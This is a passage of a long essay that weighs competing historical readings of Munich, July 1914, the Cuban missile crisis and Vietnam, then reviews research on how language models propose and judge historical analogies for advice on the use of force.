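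Critics of the revisionists also distrust Chamberlain's explanations. In 1938 he told the cabinet that the dominions' reluctance to fight was decisive, but six months later he guaranteed Poland without consulting them, though they were still reluctant. His defenders say the public's desire for peace also limited him, but his government worked to keep alternatives to appeasement out of the press. Finney reports both objections. They somewhat weaken the revisionist case, which relies heavily on what ministers and officials wrote at the time.

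The weak point of Parker's alternative is that other countries might not have joined the alliance. Charmley asked why countries that feared the Soviet Union would have cooperated with it, and whether Germany might have attacked during the talks. Michael Jabara Carley, who worked in the Moscow archives, has no doubt that Britain could have concluded a Soviet alliance in the summer of 1939 if Chamberlain had been less hostile to communism. Keith Neilson replies that Britain had good reason to examine Soviet offers critically. Andrew Stedman compared several alternatives, including the League of Nations, alliances and greater rearmament, and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler.

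Political scientists have added a different defence. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) distinguish appeasement meant to remove a grievance for good from appeasement meant to postpone a war, and argue that British policy was mainly the second kind. In their account, British leaders believed by 1936 that Germany was already stronger, and expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade. They did not think concessions would prevent an eventual war. Three scholars replied in the same journal the next year, in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009). The historian Tim Bouverie raises a difficulty in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?* (2019). After Munich, cabinet ministers urged Chamberlain to speed up rearmament, which a leader who was only trying to gain time should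 have welcomed, but he refused on the ground that he had brought back peace.

Other explanations lie between these. Christopher Layne thinks Chamberlain wanted time to make Britain strong enough to deter Germany and negotiate with it, not to fight it. In *When states appease*, Trubowitz and Harris (2014) stress that he had partisan and electoral reasons to spend money at home, and that appeasement let him reconcile these with the demand for more security.

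To someone weighing a concession today, whether Chamberlain meant to buy time matters much less than whether the time helped Britain. In *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, Pischedda (2022) accepts that Britain was buying time but shows that Germany gained more from the delay. On an index that combines military, industrial and demographic strength, Germany's share of the great powers' total rose from 14 percent in 1934 to 24 percent in 1939, while Britain's rose from 9.5 to 13 percent. In the year after Munich, France's advantage in divisions on the western front fell from 5:1 to 2.5:1, and Germany went from three armoured divisions to six. The Royal Air Force nearly doubled its aircraft, but the Luftwaffe nearly tripled its own. Germany also took over Czechoslovakia's arms stocks and factories without a fight.

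Chamberlain's defenders can answer that Britain won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with aircraft that his government had ordered. In Pischedda's account, the military historian Williamson Murray replies that German fighters could not have reached Britain to protect the bombers unless Germany first took bases in Belgium or France, and that Germany was much less likely to defeat France in 1938 than later. Murray concludes that a war in 1938 would have brought down the Nazi regime with considerably smaller losses.

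These figures make it hard to argue that the year's delay improved Britain's position against Germany. They are weaker evidence that war in 1938 would have gone well, since that depends on how hard the Czechs and the French would have fought, and Pischedda concedes that a French offensive was unlikely. Pischedda suggests that British leaders made a mistake common in business, asking "will we be stronger?" instead of "will we be stronger than our competitor?" An adviser who recommends a concession to gain time could easily make the same mistake.

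Scholars still disagree about appeasement. In *David French. Deterrence, Coercion, and Appeasement* (2024), a review of two recent books, Beiriger reports that French thinks Britain's power was not in decline and that Chamberlain in particular did not know how to use it. Peden puts more weight on the limits Chamberlain faced. DiMuccio's *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations* (1998) found that most journalists and politicians had virtually ignored the scholarship on appeasement.

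Several things are nonetheless settled, and an adviser can state them without hedging. Hitler broke the Munich agreement within six months, so the concession failed to keep the peace. Chamberlain was rearming Britain while he conceded, and even Parker rejected the charge that he had recklessly neglected its defences. Most historians now accept that Hitler's ideology drove German policy, which makes it unlikely that the Sudetenland would have satisfied him. But it would be wrong to say that historians have shown that firmness in 1938 would have prevented the war, or that they have vindicated Chamberlain.

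### July 1914

People cite July 1914 for nearly the opposite purpose, to warn that alliances, threats and military timetables can drag states into a war that none of them wants. On June 28, 1914, an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany then gave Austria-Hungary a promise of support against Serbia, now known as the blank cheque. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, Russia mobilised its army, and by August 4 Germany, France and Britain were also at war. Britain's former prime minister David Lloyd George later wrote that Europe "slithered over the brink into the boiling cauldron of war".

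That phrase captured the consensus of the 1930s, according to Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015). The victors had blamed Germany in 1919, but by the time Lloyd George wrote, most accounts blamed impersonal forces. The Open University's *The debate on the origins of the First World War* calls this view a conciliatory accident theory that freed Germany of blame.

Two of the most careful scholars of the period disagreed with the view that Europe slid into the First World War by accident. Pierre Renouvin, a French historian, held German and Austro-Hungarian leaders primarily responsible. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor, placed the final responsibility on Germany's military planners because their mobilisation plans ensured war. He also criticised Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, for not warning Germany clearly enough that Britain might fight. An adviser could take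 from that criticism the lesson that governments should state their commitments early and plainly, which has little to do with accidents.

The German historian Fritz Fischer overturned the consensus on the origins of the First World War in the 1960s. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, Fischer argued that German leaders had planned a war of aggression from December 1912, when the Kaiser met his military chiefs in what historians call the War Council. In Fischer's account, they then enlarged the army and encouraged nationalist opinion. He traced the drive to war to domestic politics, arguing that the ruling elites had blocked constitutional reform and isolated Germany with threats abroad, and came to see war as a way out of both problems.

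Conservative German historians, led by Gerhard Ritter, replied that the documents could be read in other ways. The Kaiser's marginal notes on dispatches could show that he was planning a war, or only that he was impulsive. Ritter also thought that Germany's leaders were reacting to encirclement by rival powers, especially after Britain and Russia reached an understanding in 1907. The dispute was bitter, partly because Ritter and many of his supporters had fought in the war, and partly because Fischer linked the Germany of 1914 to Hitler's.

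By the 1980s most historians had accepted Fischer's view that Germany bore a larger share of responsibility than any other great power, but few believed it had planned a war of conquest years ahead. Fischer never gave Germany sole responsibility, though some of his critics said he did. Mombauer describes the view of the 1980s as a rough consensus within which historians still differed on emphasis. Thomas Nipperdey, for instance, considered Russia's mobilisation as decisive as the blank cheque.

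Later research on the other capitals showed that Austria-Hungary's leaders had welcomed a war with Serbia and had made some of the early decisions that made a wider war probable. Stefan Schmidt argued in 2009 that France's president, Raymond Poincaré, wanted a diplomatic victory over Germany and was prepared to risk war for it. Sean McMeekin went much further in 2011, arguing that Russia was mainly responsible because it wanted Constantinople and the straits that connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. He did not convince most historians, though some now pay more attention to Russia's part.

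Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) brought this work to a very large readership. Clark prefers to ask how the war came about rather than who was guilty, but his conclusion implies that leaders in Belgrade and the five great-power capitals share responsibility somewhat equally, according to Oxford University Press (2014). He describes leaders who calculate constantly but fail to see the catastrophe their calculations will produce. The book's title makes it easy to mistake this argument for the old theory that the war was an accident. Mombauer objects that some recent accounts play down Germany's role, but notes that explanations centred on a single government have fallen out of favour.

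The advice depends on which view the adviser accepts. If Fischer was right, Germany's rivals in 1914 faced an aggressor, and the case supports much the same lesson as the popular version of Munich. If Clark is closer to the truth, 1914 is better evidence for slowing down and asking how the other side will react to each threat. An adviser who cites 1914 as a reason for restraint has taken a position in this dispute, whether or not the adviser says so.

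The popular lesson that "nobody wanted war" in 1914 is defensible if it means that few leaders wanted the war they got, but the version in which governments did not knowingly risk war no longer has much support. Historians now widely accept that Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, that Germany promised to back it, and that Russia and France had not ruled out fighting. Most have also thought Britain was more reluctant than the others.

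### Cuba 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. The popular lesson is that Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev gave way. Its best-known image comes from Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, who said during the crisis that the two sides were eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had just blinked.

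Kennedy had offered a trade. The United States had Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border, and on October 27 Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal. That evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, told Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. The United States had removed them by April 1963. Kennedy also gave a conditional public assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba.

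Only a handful of American officials knew of the offer, and they kept it secret. In December 1962 a magazine article by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, two journalists close to the president, quoted an unnamed official who accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich". The official was referring to Stevenson's suggestion that the United States give up its missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) described the meeting with Dobrynin but denied that there had been a deal. McGeorge Bundy described the offer from the American side in *Danger and Survival* (1988). At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Theodore Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days*, admitted that Kennedy's diaries were more explicit and that he had changed the account. Dobrynin's own report to Moscow became public in the 1990s.

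Kennedy's secret recordings of his White House meetings also changed how he is seen. Ernest May, who had earlier written about how policymakers misuse history, published transcripts with Philip Zelikow in *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997). On October 27 Kennedy told his advisers more than once that most people would regard the exchange of missiles as a fair trade, and that it would be hard to justify a war after refusing it. Most of them resisted. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, used the recordings in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012) to show that Robert Kennedy had taken a much harder line than his memoir suggests.

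Scholars still dispute how much the missile trade mattered in ending the Cuban missile crisis. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), found that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw when he learned of the American offer to remove its missiles from Turkey. If so, the blockade, the American preparations for an invasion and the assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba may have been enough, and the trade would have made the retreat easier without causing it. Others give the trade more weight because Khrushchev had publicly asked for it only a day before he agreed to withdraw.

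Scholars also dispute why Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba. He said he wanted to protect the island from an American invasion, and that fear was reasonable after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Many scholars think he wanted at least as much to reduce the large American lead in long-range nuclear weapons. If he mainly feared for Cuba, the American promise not to invade met his central concern, and the case becomes an example of reassurance as well as pressure.

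Historians also disagree about how far skill explains the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about until long afterwards. An American invasion, which several of Kennedy's advisers favoured, might have led to their use. On October 19 Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, called Kennedy's plan "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Kennedy had Tuchman's history of 1914 in mind and worried more about miscalculation. Historians have since rejected much of the theory that war broke out by accident in 1914, but the lesson Kennedy took from it was still useful in October 1962.

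Kennedy offered a concession during the Cuban missile crisis while a blockade was in force and an invasion force was assembling. Advisers are therefore wrong on the facts when they cite the crisis to show that firmness alone makes an opponent retreat, and they overstate the role of concessions if they cite it to show that concessions end crises.

### Vietnam

People commonly draw two conflicting lessons from Vietnam. One is to stay out of other people's civil wars, particularly long ones in places that are not vital. Record calls this the main strategic lesson that American decision-makers took from the war. The other is that politicians lost the war by restricting how the army fought, so the country should fight with full force or not at all.

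In 1998, Record described two schools of thought on the Vietnam War. One holds that the United States fatally misjudged the nature of the war and the enemy's strength, and that its ally in Saigon lacked the legitimacy and competent army it needed to survive. On this view, the United States could not have won without sacrificing more than victory was worth. George Herring's *America's Longest War* (1979) is a standard history along these lines. The rival school holds that the United States could have won, but was defeated by civilian interference, the anti-war movement and a hostile press. Some of its members also blame the generals for a poor strategy and for not confronting the politicians. Record objects that this school overlooks the enemy, since the Vietnamese communists' success explains the outcome as much as American failure does.

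Historians who think the Vietnam War was a mistake explain it in different ways. Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* (1999) that President Johnson had a real chance to withdraw in 1964 and early 1965, when allied governments and leading senators privately doubted that the war was worth fighting. Many of Johnson's own officials were also gloomy about the prospects, and Logevall thinks they escalated largely to protect the credibility of the country, the Democratic Party and themselves. This account is hard to reconcile with Khong's view that the Korean War had led officials to expect success.

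Mark Moyar made the most ambitious case against the majority view in *Triumph Forsaken* (2006), which covers 1954 to 1965. He argues that South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, was an effective leader who was winning until American officials encouraged the coup in which he died in November 1963. In Moyar's view, the coup wrecked the South Vietnamese government and made a large American war necessary. He says Johnson then made things worse by refusing to send troops into Laos to cut the supply route from the North. Moyar also defends the domino theory, the belief that a communist victory in Vietnam would bring down neighbouring governments.

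*Triumph Revisited* (2010), edited by Andrew Wiest and Michael Doidge, prints other historians' criticisms of Moyar with his replies. Much of the argument concerns Diem. Critics say Moyar trusts optimistic reports from Saigon and underrates both the insurgents' support in the countryside and the Buddhist protests of 1963. Moyar answers that his critics rely too much on American journalists who disliked Diem and on a few hostile sources.

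Moyar's argument is also weak on China. He doubts that China would have fought if American troops had entered North Vietnam in 1964 or early 1965. Chinese records that have since become available show that more than 300,000 Chinese troops served in the North between 1965 and 1969, mostly in air defence and construction. Their presence makes the fear that China would intervene, as it had in Korea, seem more reasonable than Moyar suggests, though it does not prove that China would have fought the Americans on the ground.

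Writers who think the war could have been won also disagree about when and how. Moyar thinks the best chance came before 1965. Harry Summers, an army colonel, argued in *On Strategy* (1982) that the army should have sealed off the South from the North instead of concentrating on guerrillas. Lewis Sorley, in *A Better War* (1999), thinks that the new commander and methods adopted after 1968 were succeeding and that Congress later abandoned an ally that could have survived. Moyar's account might lead someone to conclude that the United States should never undermine a difficult ally, and Sorley's that it should keep up aid after its troops have left.

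Record listed five points of "broad if not universal agreement", including that intervention was a mistake, that the war was in the first instance a civil war, and that Vietnam was of little strategic importance to the United States. In his book eight years later, Moyar rejected the view that the war was unnecessary, so these are majority opinions, not settled facts. The following facts are better established. North Vietnam directed and supplied the insurgency in the South, American officials encouraged the coup against Diem, and Johnson ruled out a ground invasion of the North. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and Saigon fell in 1975 to a conventional offensive by the North Vietnamese army.

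### Does backing down invite the next challenge?

The popular lessons of Munich and Cuba rest on the general claim that a state which backs down once will face more challenges, because others will conclude that it lacks resolve. The same claim helped take the United States into Vietnam. Political scientists use the term "reputation for resolve" for what others believe about a state's willingness to stand firm. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking on deterrence, wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that such a reputation is one of the few things worth fighting over.

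Jonathan Mercer used the crises that preceded the First World War to challenge the idea that backing down gives a state a reputation for weakness in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He drew on a finding from psychology that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other person's character, and behaviour they welcome by the circumstances. He argued that leaders therefore think a rival that stands firm is stubborn by nature, but when it backs down they credit their own pressure or the military balance, and do not conclude that it will back down next time. If Mercer is right, a state rarely gets a reputation for weakness among its enemies, though it may among disappointed allies.

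Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined what German leaders said about Britain and France in 1938 and 1939, and how American and British officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. These leaders and officials mostly considered whether the other side had the power to carry out a threat and enough at stake to want to, and gave little weight to its past conduct. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin in 1958 and 1961 and let them pass, yet Western officials did not treat his later threats as bluffs.

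Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo defended the older view in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that Mercer and Press had studied crises that were already under way. A government that expects a rival to fight may never start a crisis, so such studies could miss the cases where reputation matters most. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore analyzed statistics on many disputes between states and found that countries that had backed down faced more challenges afterwards.

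Their criticism of the earlier studies is good. Their own result is harder to interpret, because a state may back down when it is weak or when its neighbour badly wants something, and either would bring further challenges whatever anyone thought of its resolve. Statistical controls for power and earlier conflict reduce that problem but don't remove it. The two sets of findings may also be compatible, since past behaviour could affect which states get challenged but matter little once leaders face a particular threat.

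Munich offers evidence for both sides. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that his enemies were "worms" and that he had seen them at Munich, which is what the popular lesson would predict. In the same speech he dwelt on how little Britain had rearmed and how few divisions it could send to the continent, which is the kind of reasoning Press describes. Historians also disagree about Chamberlain's role. John Ruggiero argues that Chamberlain's deference convinced Hitler that Britain and France would not fight for Poland. Peter Neville believes that Chamberlain made clear that an invasion would mean war, and that Stalin's pact with Hitler made war inevitable.

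An adviser who says "if we give way here, others will test us" is making a claim that researchers have neither established nor refuted. Even the evidence that supports it describes an average over many disputes, so it does not show how much harm a particular concession would do, or whether that harm would be greater than the harm of a war.

### Live disputes and settled facts

An adviser can also mislead through false balance, which means presenting a question as open when the evidence or scholarly agreement has settled it. For example, it is misleading to say that "some historians believe" Kennedy secretly offered to remove the Jupiters, because participants on both sides left accounts of the offer. Historians do disagree about how much the offer influenced Khrushchev.

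Most academic historians of Vietnam reject Moyar's main conclusions, and McMeekin has persuaded few specialists that Russia was chiefly to blame for the First World War. An answer that gives these views the same standing as the majority's would misinform the reader, even if every sentence in it were true. Leaving out the minority views is a smaller fault when the advice does not depend on them. But an adviser who tells a president that more force would have won in Vietnam is relying on a minority view and should say so.

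A majority view is still weaker evidence than a document. Historians had largely agreed on the causes of the First World War before Fischer, and on Munich before 1961. Finney argues that opinion on Chamberlain depended more on Britain's changing sense of its own decline than on the evidence. Defences of him were multiplying before the archives opened, and his later critics used many of the same papers as his defenders. Parker, however, thought the balance of evidence favoured the critics. On either account, an adviser should report agreement about motives and alternatives as the current opinion of most scholars, and state as fact only events that the record establishes.

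| Case | Popular lesson | Main positions | Settled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich 1938 | Appeasement invites war | Avoidable folly (*Guilty Men*, Churchill); few better options (Robbins, Dilks); better options refused (Parker); a deliberate delay in order to rearm | Hitler broke the agreement within six months; Britain was rearming at the time |
| July 1914 | Great powers can stumble into a war nobody wants | A war that Germany planned (Fischer); responsibility shared among six governments (Clark); several guilty, Germany most (the usual view before 2012) | Vienna wanted war with Serbia; Berlin promised support; several governments knowingly risked a wider war |
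| Cuba 1962 | Stand firm and the opponent backs down | Military pressure was enough; the trade and the assurance to Cuba were essential; luck played a large part | Kennedy secretly offered to remove the Jupiters, and did so; he also gave a conditional assurance against invasion |
| Vietnam | Stay out of civil wars, or fight without limits | Not winnable at an acceptable cost (Herring and most historians); winnable with different choices (Moyar, Summers, Sorley) | Hanoi directed the insurgency; American officials encouraged the coup against Diem; Johnson ruled out invading the North |
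| The general claim | Backing down invites later challenges | Mostly false (Mercer, Press); true on average (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo) | Leaders often believe it; its truth remains open |

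## How models choose a past case and judge whether it fits

No known study counts the past cases that language models cite when they advise on the use of force, so nobody knows how often a model asked about Taiwan or Ukraine cites Munich, or how often it cites a less famous event that fits better. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers asked models to find parallels for historical events of all kinds, apply short stories to business problems, or forecast political events.

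An adviser who uses history has to think of suitable cases and judge whether a case fits. A model can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Finding a parallel

*Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gave models the name and description of an event and asked for a similar event from the past. A good answer for the Covid-19 pandemic is the 1918 influenza pandemic. The paper mainly tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far weaker than current models, so the scores are of historical interest, but the test's design and some of the models' habits are still worth knowing.

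The test has two sets of events. The popular set contains 20 events with a well-known parallel, which the researchers took from websites and articles about historical analogies. The general set contains 160 events with no agreed parallel: 50 each from war, politics, and culture and society, and 10 from economics.

The popular set is small because Li and colleagues found few valid pairings and left out those that people misuse or argue about. A test with an answer key needs answers that people accept. But the disputed pairings matter most when leaders consider force, and a model's score on the 20 pairings in the set is weak evidence of how it would handle them.

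When the researchers asked directly for a parallel, the models often gave the standard answer for the popular events. Three history undergraduates ranked GPT-3.5's answers, and its answers to direct requests did well on the popular set but poorly on the general one. Li and colleagues suspect that the training data included the popular pairings. If so, the models were repeating comparisons that journalists and historians had already made. A model that cites Munich when asked about a dictator's demands may be doing the same, in which case its answer is poor evidence that it compared the two situations.

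### How the test scores similarity

The general set has no answer key, so Li and colleagues devised a score for how well two events match. GPT-4 first summarises each event under four headings: topic, background, process and result. For each heading, GPT-4 then rates the abstract similarity of the two summaries, *A*, from 1 to 4. A simple program works out their literal similarity, *L*, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together, ignoring common words such as "the". The score is a sum over the four headings:

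score = sum of *w* × *A* × (0.35 − *L*)

The bracket counts as zero if *L* is above 0.35. The weight *w* is 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, and 2 each for process and result, so the highest possible score is 7.7.

Suppose GPT-4 gives the results of two events a 3 for abstract similarity. If the summaries of those results share 10 percent of their words, the result heading adds 2 × 3 × 0.25, or 1.5 points, to the score. If they share 30 percent, it adds only 0.3. The formula rewards events that work alike but involve different people and places. It also stops a model from scoring well by returning the same event under another name.

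To set the weights and the 0.35 threshold, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 produce four parallels for each popular event and asked the annotators to rank them. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with one another, and the score's rankings correlated with theirs at a little over 0.7. That correlation probably overstates how well the score matches human judgment, because the researchers chose the weights and threshold that gave the highest correlation on these same 20 events. On the general events, the same way of prompting GPT-3.5 did best by both the score and the annotators' judgment, but the researchers give no correlation for that set.

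The formula is also less suited to advice on force than to the study of past events. It gives more than a third of its weight to similarity in results, and the models read descriptions of events whose results were already known. In a crisis, the adviser is still trying to predict the result, so a model that finds good parallels for past events may do much worse.

The penalty for shared words can also lower the score of a good analogy. Someone advising on a new crisis in the Taiwan Strait would want to consider the crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. The two crises would share governments, weapons and geography, so their descriptions would share many words. The formula would lower the comparison's score for these similarities, even though they may well affect how the new crisis unfolds.

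The formula does not measure differences directly, so Munich could score well as a parallel for Ukraine even though Russia, unlike Nazi Germany, has nuclear weapons. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they mainly graded which event a model named, not its reasons for naming it.

### Getting a model to reconsider

The researchers compared several ways of prompting the models. The most elaborate, which they call self-reflection, gives the model two roles. In the first, it proposes five candidate events, and the software checks on Wikipedia that each one happened. In the second, it picks one of the five or rejects them all and writes a sentence describing what better candidates would look like. If it rejects them all, the model returns to the first role and tries again.

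The table gives the average scores for four methods. In two-stage generation, the model lists ten candidates and then chooses one. The summaries method does the same but describes every event under the four headings.

| Method | GPT-3.5, popular | GPT-3.5, general | Llama 3.1 8B, popular | Llama 3.1 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 3.97 | 3.69 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| Two-stage generation | 3.74 | 3.65 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
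| Two-stage with summaries | 4.14 | 3.83 | 3.92 | 3.90 |
| Self-reflection | 4.18 | 3.93 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Self-reflection scored highest in all four columns, and the history students also preferred its answers. But it scored only about 0.2 points higher than a direct question, and on the general events the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two methods overlap for both models. Much of the gain seems to come from the summaries, since Llama scored 3.90 on those events with summaries alone and 3.91 with self-reflection.

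One reason is that the models rarely reconsidered. Given five candidates, the model rejected the whole list for only about one event in ten. Even when it had just one candidate, it nearly always accepted it. Forcing the model through two rounds of reflection raised the score from 3.93 to 4.03, but five rounds lowered it to 3.85.

This looks much like the habit May found in policymakers, who used the first comparison that came to mind. A model may list five past wars without weighing them.

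Li and colleagues also measured what they call stereotyping, in which a model picks an event because it involves the same country or person. Self-reflection reduced stereotyping as measured by literal similarity *L*. Because the score already penalises *L*, this finding is not independent support for the method, but it does show that the models became less likely to choose events whose descriptions used the same words.

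A further experiment separated proposing candidates from choosing among them. The researchers picked one candidate at random from a model's list. This pick was usually better than a random event from their collection, so even the small models could propose plausible candidates. When the models chose, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly improved on the random pick, while the older Llama 2 7B hardly did. Choosing was harder than proposing for weak models, and it depended more on a model's capability.

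### One event, two descriptions

Li and colleagues also wrote two descriptions of the same controversial event, one from each side, and asked GPT-3.5 for a historical parallel to each. One description of January 6, 2021, said Donald Trump's supporters had gone to the US Capitol to protest election fraud and defend the Constitution. The model compared this to the storming of the Bastille, the Paris prison that a crowd captured at the start of the French Revolution. The other description said a mob had broken in to overturn a legitimate election, and the model compared this to the Reichstag fire of 1933, an arson attack on the German parliament.

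Like the event in the description the model had read, the Reichstag fire involved an attack on a parliament building and a threat to democracy, but the different causes make it a strange choice. The crowd posed the threat in the description, while in 1933 the threat came from the government's response. Hitler was already chancellor, and his government used the fire as a pretext to suspend civil liberties and arrest its opponents. Anyone who drew advice from the parallel might misjudge who threatens democracy.

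The model's choice also changed with the description of the 2020 protests in which Americans pulled down statues of Confederate leaders and slave owners. It compared the protests to the civil rights movement when given one description and to China's Cultural Revolution when given the other. But it compared Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of American surveillance secrets to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that reached the press in 1971, whether the text treated him as a defender of privacy or a traitor. The Pentagon Papers suit either view because people argued about that leak in much the same terms.

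The researchers selected these few examples and don't report how often a new description changes the answer. A changed answer is not always a mistake. The two accounts of January 6 differ on what the crowd was trying to do, and a model that relies on the account it is given should reflect that difference. The problem arises when a user sees only one description and takes the parallel as an independent judgement of the event.

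The same thing could easily happen with advice on force. A briefing that presents Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a dictator's demand for territory might lead a model to compare it to Munich, and one that stresses alliances, mobilisation and mutual fear might lead it to choose July 1914. This is an inference from a weak model's answers on other subjects, but it is still a reason to ask who wrote the briefing before giving weight to the parallel. Spellman and Holyoak found that short, accurate but selective histories of the Second World War changed how students matched its leaders with those of the Gulf War, although the selective text here described the present rather than the past.

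### Which history a model knows

A model can only choose from the events it knows about, and it probably knows some regions better than others. The History Seshat Test for LLMs (HiST-LLM), which Hauser and colleagues published in 2024, tested seven models' knowledge of history against a databank that historians and archaeologists had compiled on about 600 past societies. The models answered four-choice questions about whether a society had a given feature. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

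Those models are long out of date. The differences between regions were modest, and the questions stop at the Industrial Revolution, before nearly all the events that leaders cite in a crisis. The test shows that models' knowledge of history was patchy in 2024, but not that they knew too little about modern wars outside Europe.

Later benchmarks test historians' skills more than knowledge of events. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduced HistBench, a set of 414 questions in 29 languages. Many require a model to read manuscripts, interpret images or trace primary sources. GPT-4o answered 18.6 percent correctly, Grok 3 17.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1 15 percent. With tools for reading scanned text, translating and searching archives, GPT-4o scored 28.5 percent, so at least some of the failures came from lack of access to the sources rather than poor reasoning. Current models are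 much stronger than these three, so the scores don't show what an AI advisor can do now.

Gao, Wang and colleagues object in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* that most benchmarks test how many facts a model knows and neglect how it reasons from evidence. Their own test uses imperial China's civil service examinations. Western leaders seldom cite the history it covers, but the objection also applies to crises, because a model can know the date of every event in July 1914 and still be poor at weighing what the Kaiser's notes prove.

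For advice on force, the past cases a model raises unprompted probably matter more than those it can recall when asked. For a border dispute in the Horn of Africa, one useful case might be the war that Eritrea and Ethiopia fought from 1998 to 2000. An independent commission later awarded the disputed town of Badme to Eritrea, but Ethiopia kept control of it for years. A current model can almost certainly recount this history if a user mentions the war. Benchmarks of historical knowledge do not test whether it would bring up the war unprompted, when so much more of its training text discusses Munich.

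### Two stories and two problems

The best direct comparison of how people and models judge fit comes from business research. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a study in *Strategy Science*, tested whether both could tell a suitable analogy from an unsuitable one, a step it calls matching. For example, a drone manufacturer that plans to charge customers by the flight hour might think of companies that sell cheap razors and expensive blades. Rolls-Royce, which supplied jet engines and charged airlines by the hour, is a better match because in both businesses the maker keeps the machine and pays for repairs.

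The study gave two stories to 199 students at a French business school and to eight language models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 and o3-mini. In one, a doctor treats a patient by splitting a strong beam of radiation into weaker beams that converge on the target. The other, about dolphins, involves survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived to be counted.

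Each participant then had to solve a business problem. The radiation story was the right analogy for a problem about supplying a factory, where the solution was to split the deliveries and have them converge. The dolphin story was the right analogy for a problem about staff training, where the evidence from a trial suffered from survivorship bias. Neither story fit the other problem. About half the students received a hint that they could use one of the stories, but were not told which one. Each model answered both problems with and without the hint, 16 times in each condition, for a total of 512 responses across all models.

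Precision and recall measure different kinds of success at matching. Precision is the share of claimed matches that were right, so it falls when someone applies a story to the wrong problem. Recall is the share of available matches that someone found, so it falls when they overlook a story that would have helped. The study reports these results for the 107 students who had no hint:

| | Radiation story | Dolphin story |
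|---|---|---|
| Right story, and the student used it | 3 | 13 |
| Right story, but the student did not use it | 45 | 46 |
| Wrong story, but the student used it | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong story, and the student did not use it | 55 | 48 |
| Precision | 3 of 7, or 43% | 13 of 13, or 100% |
| Recall | 3 of 48, or 6% | 13 of 59, or 22% |

The students missed most of the useful analogies but made few false matches. Across the two stories, they claimed 20 matches, of which 16 were right, and missed 91. The 43 percent for the radiation story is based on only seven claims, so it could easily have been much higher or lower.

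With a hint, the students' precision was between 70 and 75 percent, and their recall was between 20 and 40 percent. The models' recall with the hint was close to 100 percent. Most of the models were less precise than the students, but the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reached up to 90 percent precision.

### Why the models found the right story and the wrong one

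The study's main finding, that models rarely miss a valid analogy but often accept a false one, holds only when they have a hint. Without one, most of the models had almost no recall or precision, and only Gemma 3 27B found every match. The models had just read both stories but mostly did not connect them to the problem. They were therefore much better at using a past case when told to look for one than at realising that one might help.

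The study attributes the false matches to a demand effect, meaning that the models treated permission to use a story as an instruction to use one. Each story was right for half the problems, so a model that claimed to use both stories every time would never miss a match (100 percent recall), but about half its claims would be false (50 percent precision). Perfect recall therefore doesn't show that a model can tell the stories apart, but the 90 percent precision of the best reasoning models does.

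The study relied on participants' own reports of which stories they had used, which may have added to the effect. A hint implies that a story should be used, so it may lead a model to report using one that played no part in its solution. Some of the false matches may therefore be false reports. The result is much the same for a person reading advice, since the answer still cites a case that doesn't support it.

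The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Older models, which answer without first working through the problem, tended to match on surface features. One response recommended targeted training programmes because the radiation story involved targeted beams. Reasoning models more often got the causes wrong, and this error accounted for between half and all of their false matches. They noted that the doctor had split one beam into several and concluded that the company should replace its single training programme with a different one for each department. That recommendation is reasonable in itself but has nothing to do with the flaw in the trial's evidence.

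This kind of mistake is harder to catch. One sign of a surface match is that the answer lists shared features but no shared cause. A reasoning model's answer would pass that check because it gives a plausible-sounding cause. The reader has to judge whether that cause was present in the past case and is present now, which takes some knowledge of both.

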